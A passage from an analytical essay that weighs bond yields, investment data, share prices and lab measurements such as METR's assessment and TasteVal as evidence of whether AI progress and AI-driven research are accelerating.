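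Low interest rates are just as hard to interpret. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own shares, so people who rely on wages expect to lose, and they save more and buy bonds. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), shows how rates could rise instead. If wealth at the moment of a breakthrough determines who controls the AI systems, competition for wealth can push rates up well beforehand.

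In July, Stanford's tracker changed its rating of the ten-year real interest rate from neutral to mild evidence of a take-off. Many other things can also move this rate, so the new rating adds very little evidence.

### Bond yields when new models come out

One way to separate AI's effect on yields from the effects of deficits and central banks is to measure how yields move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

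Bond yields fell around AI releases, by an average of a little over 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began ten to fifteen trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier. The changes around the other 13 were small and could be chance.

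The result holds up reasonably well. Andrews and Farboodi compared the drop with those around thousands of sets of random dates, and repeated the comparison using the dates of Federal Reserve meetings and economic data releases. The result is weaker over the longer window, where the overall drop is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing many bonds. Leaving out some combinations of two or three model releases also removes the significance.

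There are at least four ways to read it:

- **Lower expectations.** In the simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points.
- **Unequal gains.** Good news about AI makes shareholders richer and worries the people who buy bonds, as in Maresca's model.
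- **More savings.** Shareholders become richer and save much of the gain, partly in bonds. Expected growth can rise at the same time.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would make the US debt easier to repay, so investors accept a lower yield. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose this as an alternative to the pessimistic reading.

The last explanation has some evidence against it, because the price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would fit the explanation based on unequal gains, since free models spread the benefits more widely, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

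The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Thirty permanent drops of 0.1 points would have lowered yields by 3 points, yet the ten-year real yield is higher now than at the end of 2022. Either the drops faded or something else pushed yields up by even more. Ordinary movements in the yield are much larger than the reaction to a typical release. In ten days this November, the real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%* (2026).

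The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. But if good news about AI can lower yields, a low yield is weak evidence that investors expect slow growth.

### What investment implies about productivity

Companies' spending gives a more direct view of their expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify it. They proceed as follows:

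1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. The model treats this as the replacement of worn-out equipment. If a quarter wears out each year, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment.
2. Companies buy equipment until the last dollar earns just the return that investors require. If equipment becomes x times as productive in this model, they want x times as much of it.
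3. One unexpected jump in productivity took place before 2024. The companies at once raise their stock from $620 billion to x times that, then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years.
4. The companies invest $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

Setting the two totals equal gives the size of the jump:

620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 0.75x) = 2,452, so x ≈ 2.7

The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which starts at about 3% of the economy. Managers appear to believe this jump has already happened, and its full effect on output comes as companies install the equipment. On its own, the jump adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

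Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% figure to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than deriving it from investment data, so the table describes what would follow from that guess. After 2030 the chance drops to 4% a year, an estimate based on share prices. AI productivity then grows by an average of 6.8% a year, which is exponential. GDP growth keeps rising for a while only because AI becomes a larger part of the economy.

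Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is also a forecast or an estimate. If spending in 2027 matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026 instead of reaching $1,090 billion, the factor would be 2.4.

The model shows why low interest rates might be compatible with fast growth. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the outcome is so uncertain that people want to hold safe assets. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. If the model is right, today's real yield can't rule out very fast growth.

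### When investors are wrong

All this shows what managers believe, and they may be mistaken. Wachter and Wachter describe what happens if customers will not pay for much more AI. The investments lose money, share prices fall, and some companies may miss debt payments or go bankrupt. Companies then stop replacing equipment, which lowers GDP growth. They write that if the productivity boom never arrives, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

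Companies can also overspend even when they are right about the value of AI. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will be worth $1 trillion to a single winner, and each gives itself a 40% chance of winning. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they could spend up to $2 trillion on a $1 trillion market. Their estimated chances add up to 200%, which is impossible with only one winner, but no company can see this from its own estimate alone.

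Fear of losing existing business can justify even more spending. An established company that expects to lose $300 billion of business if a rival gets ahead may invest heavily in AI that adds nothing to its profits. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI* quotes an interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that "there will be overbuild" and that everybody would race.

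Wachter and Wachter try to allow for this by repeating their calculation for each company alone, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump in productivity is still 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. This answers the objection that competition alone explains the spending, but all five companies could still share the same false belief.

Overbuilding doesn't prove that a technology has little value. American railway companies built track until 1916 and later abandoned about 63% of the peak mileage, but income per person had nearly tripled during the railway era before that happened. Investors in a boom can lose money even when they are right about the technology, or they can be right for decades until a newer technology, such as the car, replaces it.

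### Is the spending speeding up?

The five companies' investment appears to grow faster than exponentially if we count all of it as AI spending. The last two columns instead assume that $150 billion a year, the level in 2023, pays for warehouses, offices and ordinary computing.

| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Multiple of previous year | Above $150 billion | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
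| 2023 | 150 | – | 0 | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 1.5 | 76 | – |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.7 | 231 | 3.0 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.0 | 605 | 2.6 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 1.4 | 940 | 1.6 |

Growth in total investment speeds up for three years, but growth in the part above $150 billion slows throughout. The total accelerates partly because a small, fast-growing part becomes a larger share of it, while the large remainder stays flat. With a baseline of $100 billion instead, the part above it grows by factors of 2.2, 2.3 and 1.5, so its growth is roughly steady and then slows. The companies don't publish how much of their investment goes to AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI investment itself has accelerated.

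Wachter and Wachter note that their model does not fit the timing of investment well. After a single jump in productivity, standard models predict a burst of investment that then slows, but total investment has sped up. This may be because managers became more optimistic each year. Shortages of chips and electricity may also have delayed spending that companies already wanted to do in 2024, in which case the later growth reflects old plans.

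Computing capacity avoids some of these problems because it leaves out warehouses and changes in chip prices. *The Epoch Brief* reports an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI that the computing power added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. These additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, so the yearly growth rate in log terms has fallen from about 1.8 to 0.9. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

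The best physical measure shows very fast exponential growth since 2024, after a slowdown. If capacity keeps growing at a steady rate, the value of AI can grow faster than exponentially only if its elasticity with respect to resources rises.

Spending by AI developers is harder to interpret. Anthropic's computing costs rose nearly 80% in the third quarter of 2026. That pace would multiply them about tenfold in a year if it continued, but one quarterly growth rate isn't enough to tell whether growth is accelerating.

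### What share prices mix together

Share prices respond within seconds, which makes them the fastest signal of all. They are also the hardest to interpret. The standard formula for a share whose dividends grow at a constant rate is:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth rate of dividends)

Wachter and Wachter use the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to infer how fast investors expect dividends to grow. In May 2026, the index's dividends were about 1.06% of its price. If investors require a return of 8% after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. That would be remarkable growth, but nobody can observe the return investors require, and if it is actually 6%, the same price implies growth of only about 5%.

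When the required return is close to the growth rate, a small change in either has a large effect on the price the formula gives. If the required return rose by 0.29 points, as the ten-year real yield did in those ten days in November, the price would fall by more than a fifth even if expected dividends stayed the same. The formula exaggerates the effect because nobody expects one growth rate forever, but the share price of any company whose profits lie mostly in the distant future is sensitive in the same way.

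Faster growth can lower share prices because it also raises the interest rate, as Chow and colleagues note. Suppose impatience is 1% a year, the curvature of utility is 2, and dividends grow as fast as consumption. With 2% growth, the required return is 5% and shares cost 33 times their annual dividends. With 10% growth, the required return is 21% and shares cost 9 times their annual dividends.

Share prices also reflect only the profits that listed companies keep. Profits can rise because a company faces little competition, and they can stay low even when users benefit greatly. Until Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, neither it nor OpenAI was listed, so investors had to invest in chip makers and cloud companies instead. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction to model releases in the S&P 500 or in the shares of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use.

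The sell-off in autumn 2026 shows that a fall in share prices can have many causes. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). The selling continued into December. The Nasdaq 100 fell by another 2.6% on the last trading day before *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reported that the real yield had edged up again.

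Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists three worries behind the November fall in tech stocks: how companies would finance their AI spending, what that spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Only the second is directly about the value of AI. A limit on new data centres could even raise the profits of companies that already own them.

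AI sales did not fall with the shares. Anthropic's growth picked up in October, while chip makers were losing value, and OpenAI's run rate held steady through November. Current sales can hold up even if investors are right to expect slower growth later. But a small change in investors' growth forecasts, or in the return they required, could have been enough to cut chip makers' share prices by a quarter. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence that AI's value will grow more slowly, and the long rise before it was equally weak evidence that growth would speed up.

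## Signals from AI doing AI research

Share prices show what outsiders expect. If a feedback loop in research is what speeds AI up, its first traces should appear inside the companies that build the models. For such a loop to raise the growth rate of AI's value, four things have to happen in turn:

1. AI does more of the research work.
2. Research output rises for a given amount of human effort and computing power.
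3. AI capability improves faster.
4. The value of AI grows faster.

AI might write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much, because researchers spend their days waiting for experiments to finish. Models could also improve faster without adding more economic value, if the gains are on tests that don't matter to customers.

### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. In June the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

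Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, covers more than code. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale of no involvement, assistance, collaboration, leading the work and working alone.

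By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely alone. The rise is too large for small rating errors to explain, but Claude was rating work done by Claude, and people might distinguish collaborating from leading differently. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can rise less than fourfold from its August level.

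OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long agents run. Until June, the agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a researcher's. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

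In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that by November, agents finished 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

### Why a large share can give a small speed-up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast, then:

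speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.8 |

Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need 74% of the original time. The 90% figure for code covers only one part of research. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, 90% of that is 27% of the job, and research would go at most 1.37 times as fast.

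The middle column also shows how a steady rise in the share could make research accelerate. Going from 50% to 75% doubles the speed, and going from 75% to 90% raises it another 2.5 times. But this depends on AI being almost instant. If AI is five times as fast as people, counting the time people spend checking its work, research can't speed up more than fivefold, whatever the share.

The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they do more of whatever becomes easier, such as running experiments, so the gain can be larger than the law predicts if the extra experiments are useful.

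### Is AI getting better at research?

A rise in research output is hard to see in company data. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the available computing power had also grown a lot, and it's unclear how much of the rise came from agents.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by giving people and models the same computing power. It tests research taste, defined here as choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test proposes experiments, and a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

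Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that matches this baseline with half the computing scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Since December 2025 the best models' score has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

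The same runs instead show steady improvement since 2023 when models are judged by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant break. Both findings can be right, because late improvements in a research project take a lot of computing. If an expert spends half the computing budget on the last few per cent of a score, a slightly better model can reach that score with half the computing and appear twice as efficient. Efficiency matters more for how quickly a laboratory gets through known kinds of problems, while the quality of the final result matters more for whether AI can go beyond them.

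TasteVal has several limits that suggest it may overstate how well models do frontier research. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in 540 of the models' submissions, though they found none in the human submissions either. The tasks have quick, clean scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' scores roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Both models' scores fell by similar proportions, so the growth rate may be similar on messier work. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on.

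Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two research proposals, using 92 pairs. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest effort and 48%, about chance, at low effort.

Even if TasteVal's efficiency trend is real, it has steepened only once, which is weak evidence that its growth rate will keep rising.

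### Is capability improving faster?

Anthropic has moved closer to saying that AI has doubled the pace of its research progress, but has not said so. Its August risk report described AI research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

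Companies publish a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each new model. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 from the card for a model in the smaller Haiku series. Neither figure meets Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling caused by AI.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure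 were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence for this is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of Anthropic's acceleration would not be real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

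Readers can't check much more than this, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding still deserves some weight because METR published its doubts along with its estimate. The result is also well above the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected this year, as Mowshowitz recalls. That makes it harder to dismiss as a wishful reading of the data. But a single jump would fit either a feedback loop that has just started or a one-time gain that is now complete.

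### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also rules out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. Cotra works out what the guess implies for researchers:

- Capability depends on better software as well as on training compute. If each normally provides half of progress and training compute keeps its old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
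- Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the gain may have to be around 10 times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about 12 times, which roughly agrees but is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

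Under Amdahl's law, the work that Claude doesn't lead limits the overall speed-up, which makes the implied gain harder to explain. If Claude did the 26% it leads instantly, people and AI together would have to do the other 74% about three times as fast for a fourfold gain, and nearly seven times as fast for a ninefold one. That is possible, since AI at least collaborates on most of that work, but Anthropic has not published how much time the collaboration saves. In February, when Claude led less than 1% of the work, capability had already been improving at the faster rate for months. Either collaborating with AI speeds up research far more than having Claude lead the work, or much of the early speed-up had other causes.

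Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of the acceleration to growth in compute, the computing power available for research. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase in log terms. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half.

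METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection, because research compute also includes all the experiments along the way. Even if the objection is right, AI could still be the ultimate cause, if it is the reason Anthropic buys more computing for research. But that feedback loop could run only as fast as the company can pay for chips and data centres and get them built. A loop that ran through software alone could be much faster, provided that gains in software outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

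### Benchmark tasks and real work

Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary research. Naam tests this by comparing the length of tasks that AI can finish with 80% success on benchmarks and inside companies. For the best models on 1 September, an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Matching the models on both sides reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times.

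One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index, from which the extrapolation starts, may be a poor guide to task length. The objection has some merit, since METR doesn't trust its own measurements above 16 hours, and any error in converting one scale to the other adds to the gap.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would explain why METR sees acceleration at Anthropic, but not why two measurements of the same OpenAI model differ by a factor of 33.

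The last objection is that real work includes tasks nobody could finish, but we can put a rough limit on this effect. Agents succeed at 80% of the 12-minute tasks, so at most a fifth of those can be impossible. If a fifth of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks were also impossible, the agents' 46% success rate would be about 58% on the possible ones. That is still below 80%, so the corrected horizon would be under about three hours, which is 15 times 12 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it unless they are much more common among long tasks.

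When testing for acceleration, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing, and Naam finds that it grew from June to October. Four months is a short record, but it covers the period when benchmark progress was supposedly twice as fast.

### From capability to value

If faster progress leads to faster growth in value, revenue should speed up some time after capability does. This seemed to happen in early 2026. TasteVal's break came in December 2025, and revenue surged within months. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. He attributed much of the rise to Anthropic's growing share of the total, and asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year.

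Faster progress on benchmarks did not keep revenue growth from slowing in the second half of the year. METR estimates that AI capability improved at double speed up to October, but growth in the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic slowed after August, from about 6.6-fold a year to 3.1-fold. A shortage of computing power or falling prices could have hidden growth in value.

### Which series would settle each link

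Some of the necessary data already exist, though mostly in the hands of the companies.

| Link | Series to follow | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the work | Anthropic's ratings of AI-led work, and OpenAI's data on agents | Outsiders rate a sample of the same tasks, weighted by the hours that people used to spend on them |
| Output per person and per unit of computing rises | TasteVal, and OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher | Teams with and without AI get the same computing power, and judges compare their results without knowing which is which |
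| Capability improves faster | The Epoch Capabilities Index for all developers, and the internal task horizons of OpenAI and Google | The growth rate rises again after its first jump, in internal work as well as on benchmarks |
| Value grows faster | Combined revenue, corrected for prices | Growth speeds up after each acceleration in capability, with a similar delay each time |

Two practical obstacles are uneven disclosure and redaction. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), includes data on research inputs, activity and outputs, along with the company's own version of the Epoch index. Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, but their work will help the public only if Anthropic redacts less than it did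 for METR.
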